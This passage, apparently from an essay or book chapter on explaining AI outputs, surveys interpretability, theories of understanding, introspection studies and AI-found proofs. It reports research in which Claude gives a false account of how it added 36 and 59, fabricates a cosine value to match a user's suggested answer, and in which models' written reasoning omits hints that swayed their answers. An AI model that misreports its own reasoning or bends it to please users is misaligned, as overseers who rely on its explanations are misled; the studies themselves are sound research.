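Suppose our worlds are four equally probable earlier borrowers, and the first two defaulted. A neuron in the bank's new network has activities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for them. The exponentials of these activities are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the probability of default rises from 0.5 to 10.11/12.11, or about 0.83. The odds rise from 1 to about 5.05, so the neuron supports default with a strength of ½ log 5.05, or about 0.81. If the first and third borrowers rent their homes, the same neuron also supports "this borrower is a tenant", with a strength of about 0.41. The method can therefore describe neurons that respond to several things at once, as many do. For a group of neurons, researchers add the vectors.

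Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. Neurons in the early layers supported particular digits only weakly, while later ones supported or opposed them strongly. To test whether the network depends on these neurons as the vectors suggest, the researchers took the 20 neurons in a late layer that most opposed the correct digit and set each to its average activity minus three times its current activity. This changed the network's answer every time for every digit except 1. Steering the network to a particular wrong digit was harder. Changing the 20 neurons that most supported the chosen digit worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

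They then trained a network with an added penalty whenever the output neuron for a digit gave that digit weak support. Steering now worked 60 to 80 per cent of the time for every digit. On pictures containing noise designed to fool it, the network classified 78.6 per cent correctly at one noise level and 44.6 per cent at a higher level, compared with 69.9 and 27.1 per cent for an otherwise identical network without the penalty.

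Another experiment used Alabama census data to predict whether people earned more than a given amount. The researchers penalised a network if its output neuron supported a prediction of high income more strongly for one sex than the other. With a threshold of $25,000, the penalty reduced this difference without making the predictions less accurate. At $50,000 there was no difference to reduce, but the network did better on one standard measure of fairness.

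In the last experiment, Hornischer and Leitgeb looked for neurons connected with positive and negative opinions in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, as it classified sentences from film reviews. Changing ten of the 896 values in its last layer reversed 97.9 per cent of its correct "positive" answers and 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" ones. These figures are less impressive because the model had only two answers to choose from, so disrupting one may be enough to produce the other. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that bigger models and harder tasks still need testing.

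The reasons this method finds may not be the network's own. In one of the theory's examples, a sky full of black clouds supports the proposition that it will rain, but it is a reason only for someone who sees it. A neuron's activity is likewise a reason for a researcher who can measure it. The researcher also chooses the worlds, the propositions and the starting probabilities. In our example, the neuron supports "this borrower is a tenant" only because of which borrowers are in the sample, and the network may not use housing status at all.

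Unlike the clouds, the interventions show that the network's answers depend on some of these neurons. That is enough for motivating reasons in the functional sense of Baum and colleagues, and it is better evidence than a surrogate can provide. It isn't enough for Graff, because the experiments don't show that the network takes a neuron's activity to favour an answer. The extra training also differs from the self-regulation that Peters describes, because the researchers, rather than the network itself, held the network to a standard. Herbert probably doesn't need his hiring system to meet Graff's requirement or regulate itself. If the method worked on that system, he could see what information had moved April down the list and decide for himself whether it should have.

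## Explaining an output and a model's understanding of it

Whether people can explain a model's output is a separate question from whether the model understands it. Herbert could learn how his hiring system ranked April even if the system doesn't understand what a job is. The two questions are easy to confuse because a person who understands what she has said can usually explain it.

The loan rule shows that we can explain an output without the model understanding anything. Suppose the bank made up its multipliers and the scores have nothing to do with who repays. The rule then understands nothing about borrowers on any theory of understanding. We can still go through the calculation that led to a refusal. We can also set out what the refusal commits the bank to and what counts against it, which would now include the repayment records.

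A system can also understand something when no explanation is available. Freeborn (2026) points out in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that an athlete who reliably catches balls understands something about how they move, even with no training in physics. People could recognize this understanding long before anyone knew how the brain produces it, and the athletes couldn't have explained it either. Similarly, a network might track a feature of the atmosphere that meteorologists have no concept for, and use it to forecast storms in conditions unlike any in its training. The network would arguably understand something about storms, even though nobody could explain its forecasts in terms that people follow.

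Explaining an output is less independent of the model's understanding if the explanation has to give the model's reasons. On Graff's view, a model that understands nothing has no reasons to report, though a model could still have reasons we can't discover. The functional account of Baum and colleagues seems to give even the loan rule reasons, so on that account a model can have reasons without understanding anything.

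An explanation can still be evidence about whether a model understands its outputs. If researchers found that a network had stored every training example and simply looked up the nearest one, they could explain all its outputs and would have good reason to deny that it understood any of them.

### Understanding as internal structure

Freeborn sets a standard that an artificial system could meet without having a mind like ours. A system understands some property of a thing in the world if it meets four conditions:

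- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, or "bridge principles", connect parts of the model with parts of the thing.
- The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

A physics student who wants to know how many nuclei in a sample of unstable barium have not yet decayed can write d*N*/d*t* = −λ*N*, where *t* is the time on the laboratory clock, *N* is the expected number of remaining nuclei, and λ comes from a measured half-life. These links between the symbols and what they stand for are the bridge principles. The equation has the same pattern as the decay, so by solving it she can predict how many nuclei will be left and see that the rate of decay depends on how many remain. In a deployed network, the bridge principles include the fixed procedures that turn measurements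 into inputs and raw outputs into predictions. The whole forecasting system, presumably including its correction for how rare storms are, would therefore be what understands storms.

The condition about memorising has a mathematical version. Let *L*(*D*) be the length of the shortest list of the training data, *L*(*H*) the length of a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) the length of whatever we still have to write down about the data once we have the hypothesis. The hypothesis compresses the data only if

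*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

A lookup table fails this test because it is as long as the data. A model can pass without understanding, though. The classifier that recognised tench by anglers' fingers had learned a very compact rule, but the rule was about photographs of anglers. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, which checks whether the prediction stays roughly the same when we change things that shouldn't matter, such as the background of a picture.

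Understanding of this kind comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict Mars's position a short time ahead by interpolating between his observations. Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force. Freeborn thinks that deep networks often understand parts of their subjects but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning they rely on many fragments that are each dependable locally, where a scientist would want a few reusable principles. This would explain why a model can do well on a hard problem and fail on an easy one. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, because we would have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

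The standard is deliberately easy to meet. If the bank's scores did predict repayment, the loan rule would seem to meet all four conditions, since a short formula that works for new applicants isn't a memorised list. The rule would then count as understanding a little about borrowers. Anyone who finds this absurd thinks understanding requires more than a structure that tracks the facts.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, goes further in the same direction by defining knowing. If a system can produce *N* independent outputs and its full description takes *C* bits, its "intelligence density" is log *N* / *C*. It knows a subject if *N* grows without limit as the subject grows while *C* stays the same. A short program that adds numbers of any length therefore knows addition, but a circuit that adds numbers up to 64 bits long does not, because longer numbers would need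 a larger circuit. This is true even if the program and the circuit agree on every sum that anyone ever gives them. Choi treats understanding as a further topic, but on both accounts outputs alone can't show whether a system meets the standard, and we have to know something about how it produces them.

### Understanding as answering for a claim

Under Brandom's standard, a speaker must keep track of her commitments and revise them when a challenge shows that they conflict, and a program for long addition does neither.

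Sambrotta (2026) argues in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* that chatbots simulate assertions, in what he calls "degenerate speech acts". He uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in line with it. A child learns to speak among people who treat what she says as right or wrong and expect her to answer for it. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and it learns further statistical patterns when developers later train it on people's corrections.

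The statistical part of this argument is weak, because a description of a child's brain would also mention only regularities. Finding regularities in a model therefore doesn't show that there is nothing more to it. The claim that nobody vouches for the model's words is stronger. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well. They think it lets us discuss what a model's sentences mean without deciding whether the model has intentions. The two positions can be combined, because a sentence can get its meaning from the inferences that English speakers accept even if the model that produced it has undertaken no commitment.

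*From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) reports a small practical test of Brandom's standard. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The answer committed Claude to four claims: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give "genuine comfort", they also carry risks such as dependency, and regulation is therefore better than a ban.

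The next prompt asked Claude to reconsider the question in harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude accepted that companies might exploit lonely people for profit but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps instead of banning them. Muhammad objects that this reply doesn't revise the claim about free choice, even though manipulation makes a choice less free. The comparison with social media also needed an argument that regulation is enough when a product exploits people.

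The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. Claude acknowledged a "significant tension" with its earlier answer and said that severe, widespread harm would make a ban easier to defend. But it never said its claim about comfort was false, and it spoke of the evidence as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational speaker would revise her view but did not revise its own.

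The model's answers can be read more charitably. The evidence was hypothetical, and a careful person who hears "suppose studies showed this" also answers in conditionals. The claims also don't plainly conflict, since a drink can give someone genuine comfort and still damage her health. In any case, one conversation shows very little. Another run might have produced a clean retraction, another model might have behaved differently, and Muhammad did not give people the same prompts for comparison.

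Muhammad accepts that many people would hedge just as Claude did, but argues that other people can remind a person next week of what she said and hold her to the revision, whereas nothing holds Claude to what it said. This argument is better than the test, and it doesn't depend on the test's result, because even if Claude had explicitly retracted its claim, Muhammad could still have said that nobody could hold it to the retraction.

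The two standards need not conflict, because one concerns how well a system models its subject and the other concerns whether it takes responsibility for its claims. A forecasting network could have a good internal model of storms without ever taking responsibility for a forecast. A weather presenter with only a rough idea of how the atmosphere works could defend the forecast, then withdraw it and apologise if it turned out to be wrong.

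### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Language models can also explain their own outputs when asked, but those explanations may not be true. Anthropic researchers who mapped parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a small, clear case of a false explanation. They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95.

The map showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer. In it, components that respond to adding something near 57 fed others that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these favoured sums near 92. The other path dealt only with last digits, and its components that respond to a 6 and a 9 favoured sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

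The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This is the method children learn at school, but there was no sign of it on the map. According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its internal numbers until it added correctly, by whatever method worked, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

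Claude gives a false account of how it adds and may hardly understand its own method, but it may still understand addition fairly well. The component for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. For instance, it helps the model complete the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. By Freeborn's standard, this is some evidence that Claude has a reusable grasp of how last digits combine and hasn't just memorised sums.

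The stated method explains different things under different views of explanation. On the inferential view, it is an excellent explanation regardless of what happened inside Claude. It shows what 95 follows from, and a child who doubts the answer can check every step and use the same steps to add 47 and 38.

On the process view, the explanation fails because Claude didn't carry a 1. Like the clerk's version of the loan formula, it matches the outputs but not the steps that produced them.

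On the reasons view, the facts about the ones and the tens are good reasons to believe the answer is 95, but they aren't what led Claude to it. They could become so later if Claude started adding by carrying, as a person sometimes comes to act on a reason she invented.

The researchers had asked Claude how it got the answer, and its reply gave a false account of the process.

### Whether people do any better

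One could argue that this standard is unfair to Claude. When a girl says she carried the one, she is describing the arithmetic, not her neurons. People explain their thinking by its content and know almost nothing about the mechanism, yet nobody considers their explanations wrong.

This is a good defence of explaining at the level of content, but it doesn't justify Claude's explanation. "I carried the one" is a claim about content, and it is false at that level. A true explanation at that level would be "I could tell the answer was a little over 90, and I knew it had to end in 5", which doesn't mention any component of the network. If the girl had guessed this way and then told her teacher that she had carried, we would say she had described the wrong method, whatever her neurons were doing.

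A better defence is that people often get the content wrong too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons that demonstrably hadn't caused their choices. Some philosophers think self-knowledge generally works this way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention Peter Carruthers, who holds that we learn about our own minds by the same sort of inference we use on other people. The girl might say she carried because that is how people do sums, and Claude seems to have arrived at its answer in much the same way.

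If that is right, we should trust people's accounts of their thinking less, but we have no reason to trust Claude's more. A girl who has done the sum on paper can also look back at the small 1 above the tens column, but Claude had written only "95", so it had no written working to consult.

### When written reasoning leaves something out

Even when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many now do, that reasoning may not be what leads to the answer. In the same Anthropic study, one step of a problem required Claude to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, and then multiply it by 5. When the user mentioned getting 4 as the final answer, Claude worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning changed to match it. On a similar problem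 that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

In most experiments, researchers can't look inside a model in this way, so they use hints. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

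Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The worst model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its influenced answers, and the best model's in 89.9 per cent. How a model was trained predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and across all the models it was only 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

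These figures are less certain than they appear because someone has to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

Young also counted keywords in both the reasoning, which users often don't see, and the final answer. About 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. The numbers don't establish this, because a model can mention a hint without recognising that it made any difference, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. But the gap still matters to anyone who sees only the answer, as most people do.

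Even reasoning that mentions everything may have no effect on the answer. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short or putting mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on those steps. In early work of this kind on Claude models, Tamera Lanham and colleagues found that the effect varied a great deal from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also uses planted errors, identifies the difficulty of the task as one reason for the variation. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so any steps it writes probably don't affect the answer, but it might need to carry on paper to add two thirty-digit numbers. An explanation that describes carrying could therefore be true of the long sum even if it is false of the short one.

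### Whether models can detect their own states

A model would need some access to its internal activity to report how it reached an answer. This access is hard to test by asking questions, because models have read many descriptions of human introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity and testing whether the model could detect the change. Lindsey recorded the model's activity as it read text in capital letters, subtracted its activity on a comparison text, and added the resulting pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation. The model had been told that researchers might inject "thoughts" and had to say whether it noticed one.

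Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it noticed an injected thought and that the thought had to do with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed this. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected idea about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail and that they may make up the other details they report, such as how an injected thought feels.

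Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one in which people defended choosing a face they had not chosen. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" where it didn't belong in Claude's side of a conversation, then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude seems to have checked the word against something inside itself, which the people shown the wrong photograph did not do, but it was fooled just as easily.

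Singh and colleagues doubt that such results show introspection. A model might notice that something is odd without noticing that the oddity is inside it. Since nobody outside Anthropic can tamper with Claude's activity, they tested this on models whose weights are public. They added a condition in which they left the model's activity alone and told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers gave them the option of answering that the text was responsible, Llama scored close to chance, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

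*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which the text contained no clue to the answer. The researchers injected a pattern at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". Guessing among the ten places would be right 10 per cent of the time, but three models averaged between 44 and 66 per cent. They were less reliable when nothing had been injected. One of them correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of such trials when the places were labelled with shuffled numbers.

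Zou and colleagues also traced how the model produces its answer. A small group of components in the middle of the network affects whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two components in a later layer help select the place it names. When the researchers redirected the attention of these later components to a different place, the models most often named that place. In reply to critics, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues set a stronger requirement, that the model represent its own state as a state, so part of the dispute is about what "introspection" means.

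*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard such a task is. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, disturbed its internal activity on one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. A very simple classifier that read the model's activity just before it answered was right 99.1 per cent of the time. Early in the model's training, the classifier scored 98.3 per cent while the model was still guessing. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the classifier found the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for chance. The disturbance is easy to detect from the model's activity, so a model can report it without any general ability to look inside itself.

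The two studies' results also differ on what a model can detect. Random patterns with no meaning went undetected in Zou and colleagues' experiments. But half of the patterns that Rubin and colleagues used were random, and their model couldn't have reached 89.6 per cent without locating most of those. Rubin and colleagues used strong disturbances that covered whole sentences, which may account for the difference.

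These tasks are far from explaining an output, which matters more here than who is right about introspection. A driver can feel an engine shudder without knowing how the engine works. Similarly, a model that locates a planted disturbance hasn't shown that it could report the two paths by which it added 36 and 59.

### Training a model to describe itself

Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, so an obvious remedy is to train a model on true explanations of itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a model and trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one task, the copy had to predict whether removing a hint would change the original's answer to a multiple-choice question and, if so, what the new answer would be. In another, it had to predict how the original would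 answer a factual question, such as which country Paris is the capital of, after they replaced part of the original's internal activity with activity from a sentence about Rome. For comparison, they trained a different model to make the same predictions. The table gives the percentage of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were entirely correct.

| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
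|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 83.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 8.9 | 5.0 |

The improvement is large, and Qwen learned to predict itself better than Llama learned to predict Qwen, an advantage Li and colleagues call privileged access. Another of their tasks suggests that this advantage comes from having internal patterns similar to those of the model being explained, rather than from anything like a person's special view of her own mind. They gave models patterns of activity from inside Llama-3.1-8B and asked what sort of text would produce them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70, but Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.

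Other evidence on privileged access is mixed. According to Singh and colleagues, Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than another model with the same information, though it might do so by running through the task internally and reporting the answer it would give. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that a model's verdicts matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' verdicts did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers need evidence of how the model produces them.

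A self-description can be useful whether or not it counts as introspection. If a model's statement that "without the hint I would have answered C" is correct, it shows how the output depends on the input, which is what Buijsman's definition requires. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half of them. Li and colleagues still recommend checking such reports against experiments when the stakes are high, because the training rewards a model for matching the results of particular tests, and nobody knows how well it would describe anything those tests don't cover.

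Training could make Claude's explanation of its arithmetic match its method by changing either one. Developers could teach Claude to say that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. That would accurately answer the question Claude was asked, but a child who wanted to know why 36 and 59 make 95 would learn less from it than from the false explanation that Claude carried the one. Li and colleagues also suggest training models to behave as their explanations say they do. Claude would then have to carry the one, and its explanation would both describe its method and show the child that the answer is right.

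## Correct outputs that people do not yet understand: proofs and chess moves

Proofs are a good test of the claim that showing inferential relations is enough to explain an output. When a model returns a proof, the output already includes what the theorem follows from. Mathematicians expect to be able to check every step, just as a child who knows how to carry the one can check that 36 + 59 = 95. If mathematicians can accept every step and still not see why the theorem is true, a derivation isn't always an explanation.

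### What Lean checks

Many of the proofs that AI models found in 2026 came with a version in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in full detail. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, readers don't have to look for gaps in it, but they still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

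Lean requires routine steps in as much detail as important ones. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He considers one proof about randomised algorithms beautiful because it comes down to a single formula. On paper, the main work after finding the formula is an argument about probabilities, which Claude can formalise in Lean fairly easily. But Lean also requires a proof that a computer can evaluate the formula reasonably fast. Fortnow thought this so obvious that he didn't mention it when he wrote about the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to formalise. Much of a complete Lean proof would therefore deal with something that no reader doubts.

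### Proofs that show why

Philosophers distinguish proofs that only show that a theorem is true from proofs that also show why. Marc Lange discusses an example from a calculator's keypad, which has 7, 8, 9 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 1, 2, 3 at the bottom. Typing the three digits of any row, column or diagonal, then the same digits in reverse, gives a six-digit number. The left column gives 741147 from the top down, or 147741 from the bottom up. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37.

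We can prove this with sixteen divisions, beginning with 147741 = 37 × 3993 and 123321 = 37 × 3333. The proof is complete, and Lean could check it easily, but the theorem still looks like a coincidence.

Another proof starts from the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced. If we call them *a*, *a* + *d* and *a* + 2*d*, the six-digit number is

100,000*a* + 10,000(*a* + *d*) + 1,000(*a* + 2*d*) + 100(*a* + 2*d*) + 10(*a* + *d*) + *a*

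= 111,111*a* + 12,210*d*

= 1,221 × (91*a* + 10*d*)

and 1,221 is 33 × 37.

According to Lange, the theorem is striking because all sixteen numbers share a factor, and the second proof differs from the first by deriving this from something else they share. Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterising property of the things it is about, so we can get new theorems by changing the property and keeping the idea. For example, the same algebra shows that a number made from four evenly spaced digits, such as 24688642, is always divisible by 1,111. Kitcher's theory also favours the second proof, because one pattern of argument replaces sixteen calculations and covers numbers that aren't on the keypad, such as 135531.

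Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued, against Steiner, that a proof explains only relative to what someone wants to know. Someone who only wants to know whether 37 divides 147741 needs just one division. This seems right, but the proofs still differ in a way that doesn't depend on the reader, because the algebra leads to the theorem about four digits and the list of divisions doesn't.

Both proofs show what the theorem follows from, so a valid derivation isn't sufficient for explaining why a theorem is true. But an explanation on the inferential view requires more than a derivation. The algebra also shows that the result depends on the digits being evenly spaced. The digits 1, 2 and 4 are not, and 37 does not divide 124421. If we count such what-if relations as inferential, as we had to for the flagpole, the keypad example is a problem only for a narrow version of the view, on which any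 sound derivation counts as an explanation.

### A refutation that came before its explanation

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions, each offering three options, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the *n* variables meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed number *c* above zero, and computer scientists have since derived many other results from this assumption.

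In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that refute it. OpenAI's takes about 2ᴱ steps, where *E* is at most a constant times

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)

If we take the constant to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, *E* is half of *n* when there are 2²⁵⁶ variables and a sixteenth of *n* when there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. As *n* grows, *E* eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the paper's best version of the algorithm tries every assignment unless the variables and clauses (the conditions) number at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹. No computer could store such an input, so nobody can learn why the algorithm is fast by watching it run. Lean does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended result, so people have to. Szeider did, and found that it does, though with a slightly weaker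 bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

People accepted the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis before they understood it. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has a label for how much of the paper people understand, set to "some parts". A Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, writing 14 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in the process. Those tokens may help explain how Claude came up with the algorithm, but explaining why 3-SAT doesn't need exponential time requires a better proof.

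By the time of Fortnow's post, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted another proof, aiming for simplicity rather than the best bound. Fortnow told readers who wanted to understand the refutation to start with O'Donnell's. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reproduces their statement on how they used AI. They say that the main ideas are their own, and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches and for turning sketches into formal proofs.

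The simpler proofs gave readers an argument they could follow, though they added little certainty because Lean had already accepted a proof. They also showed that the refutation doesn't depend on the work needed for the best bound, since they omit that work and still refute the hypothesis. This might have been hard to tell from the original paper alone.

### What follows from the refutation

An inferential explanation also has to show what follows from a claim. Researchers have done much of this for ETH, and much of that work doesn't require understanding the proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the many results that assumed the hypothesis. It proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990, and proves this equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any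 fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this because their exponent, *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), eventually exceeds *n*^*c* for every such *c*.

One of the affected results is about finding a route through a flat network that visits every junction once and returns to the start. A 3-SAT problem with *s* variables and clauses can be converted into such a network with about *s*² junctions. An algorithm that solved the route problem for *n* junctions in 2^(*n*^0.4) steps would therefore solve the 3-SAT problem in about 2^(*s*^0.8) steps, which the older hypothesis rules out. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √*n*. The older hypothesis gives a slightly weaker result, ruling out any exponent that is a fixed power of *n* below one half.

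This argument uses the running time of the new algorithms but not how they work. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that, by an already known reduction, the refutation also disproves the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, which concerns meeting as many conditions as possible. Neither original paper had stated this consequence.

A computer scientist who has the Lean proof and a complete list of such consequences can show what the refutation follows from and what follows from it, but she may still have no idea which feature of the algorithm saves the time. This is a serious problem for the claim that inferential relations are sufficient. An inferentialist can reply that she is missing further inferential relations, such as which steps the result would fail without and which ones only improve the bound. This reply answers the objection, but it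 makes the view more demanding. Someone could in principle recover these relations from the Lean proof by removing steps and seeing what fails, but the proof doesn't display them.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed and OpenAI's model proved in early October. It concerns equations that each fix the difference between two unknowns, counting around a clock with *p* hours. If all the equations can hold together, we can choose a value for one unknown and work out the others connected to it. The conjecture says that if only 99 per cent can hold together, then for a large enough *p* it is NP-hard even to find values that satisfy 1 per cent. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.)

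The proof came with a Lean version, but *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that it appeared nobody yet understood it, or almost any of the other 371 results OpenAI released with it. Aaronson quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It relied on earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results didn't rule out the approach, and she called its central construction "some alien craziness". She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component achieved, and it pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper.

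Moshkovitz then spent several weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with Astra. By the end of October, she was giving talks on her "mental map" of it. In the abstract that Aaronson posted, she identifies the new idea as a code (a redundant way of writing information) that she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and she promises to show how it fits into the rest of the argument. She also mentions two ingredients that interest her for their own sake: a quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one, and a bound on a probability that uses a trick with harmonic numbers.

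All of this is inferential. Moshkovitz can now say what the new code contributes, how it relates to constructions specialists already know, and which of its pieces might work elsewhere. By Steiner's standard, identifying those pieces would be the best evidence that people have found an explanation, especially if somebody uses one to prove another theorem.

Mathematicians had already learned from an earlier AI proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called its method "clever" and "elegant". Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that mathematicians including Will Sawin then constructed a counterexample to a different conjecture, doing almost all the work themselves but taking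 their inspiration from the model's proof. So a proof found by a machine can still show people why a theorem is true, and they can use its idea whether or not the model understood it.

### A move without a derivation

Chess players can sometimes prove that a move wins by listing every reply and showing that each one leads to checkmate. Most strong moves come without such a proof. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, chooses moves by combining a neural network's assessment of positions with a search through some of the possible continuations. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) shows a position where most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep playing on the kingside. AlphaZero moves its queen to c1 instead. Its search includes several lines that turn out well for White, but these are only a sample of the possible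 lines, so they don't prove that the move wins.

Schut and colleagues wanted to find out whether people could learn what AlphaZero knows and they don't. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It has to be useful for some task, as the concept of a beak is useful for recognising birds, and it has to leave out anything irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept *c* as a direction in the activity of a layer *l*, and look for it by solving

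minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that the constraints for the concept hold

*v* is the list of numbers that gives the direction, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Keeping this sum small tends to set many of the numbers to zero, which removes what is irrelevant. The constraints can apply to a single position or a sequence of positions. Sequences matter because the researchers were mainly looking for concepts that lead to a plan.

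They then discarded most concepts that a player couldn't use or already knew. They kept a concept only if another AI system that hadn't learned it could learn it and do better at a task as a result. The concept also had to contain information present in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from its representations of human games. The researchers made puzzles from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts well.

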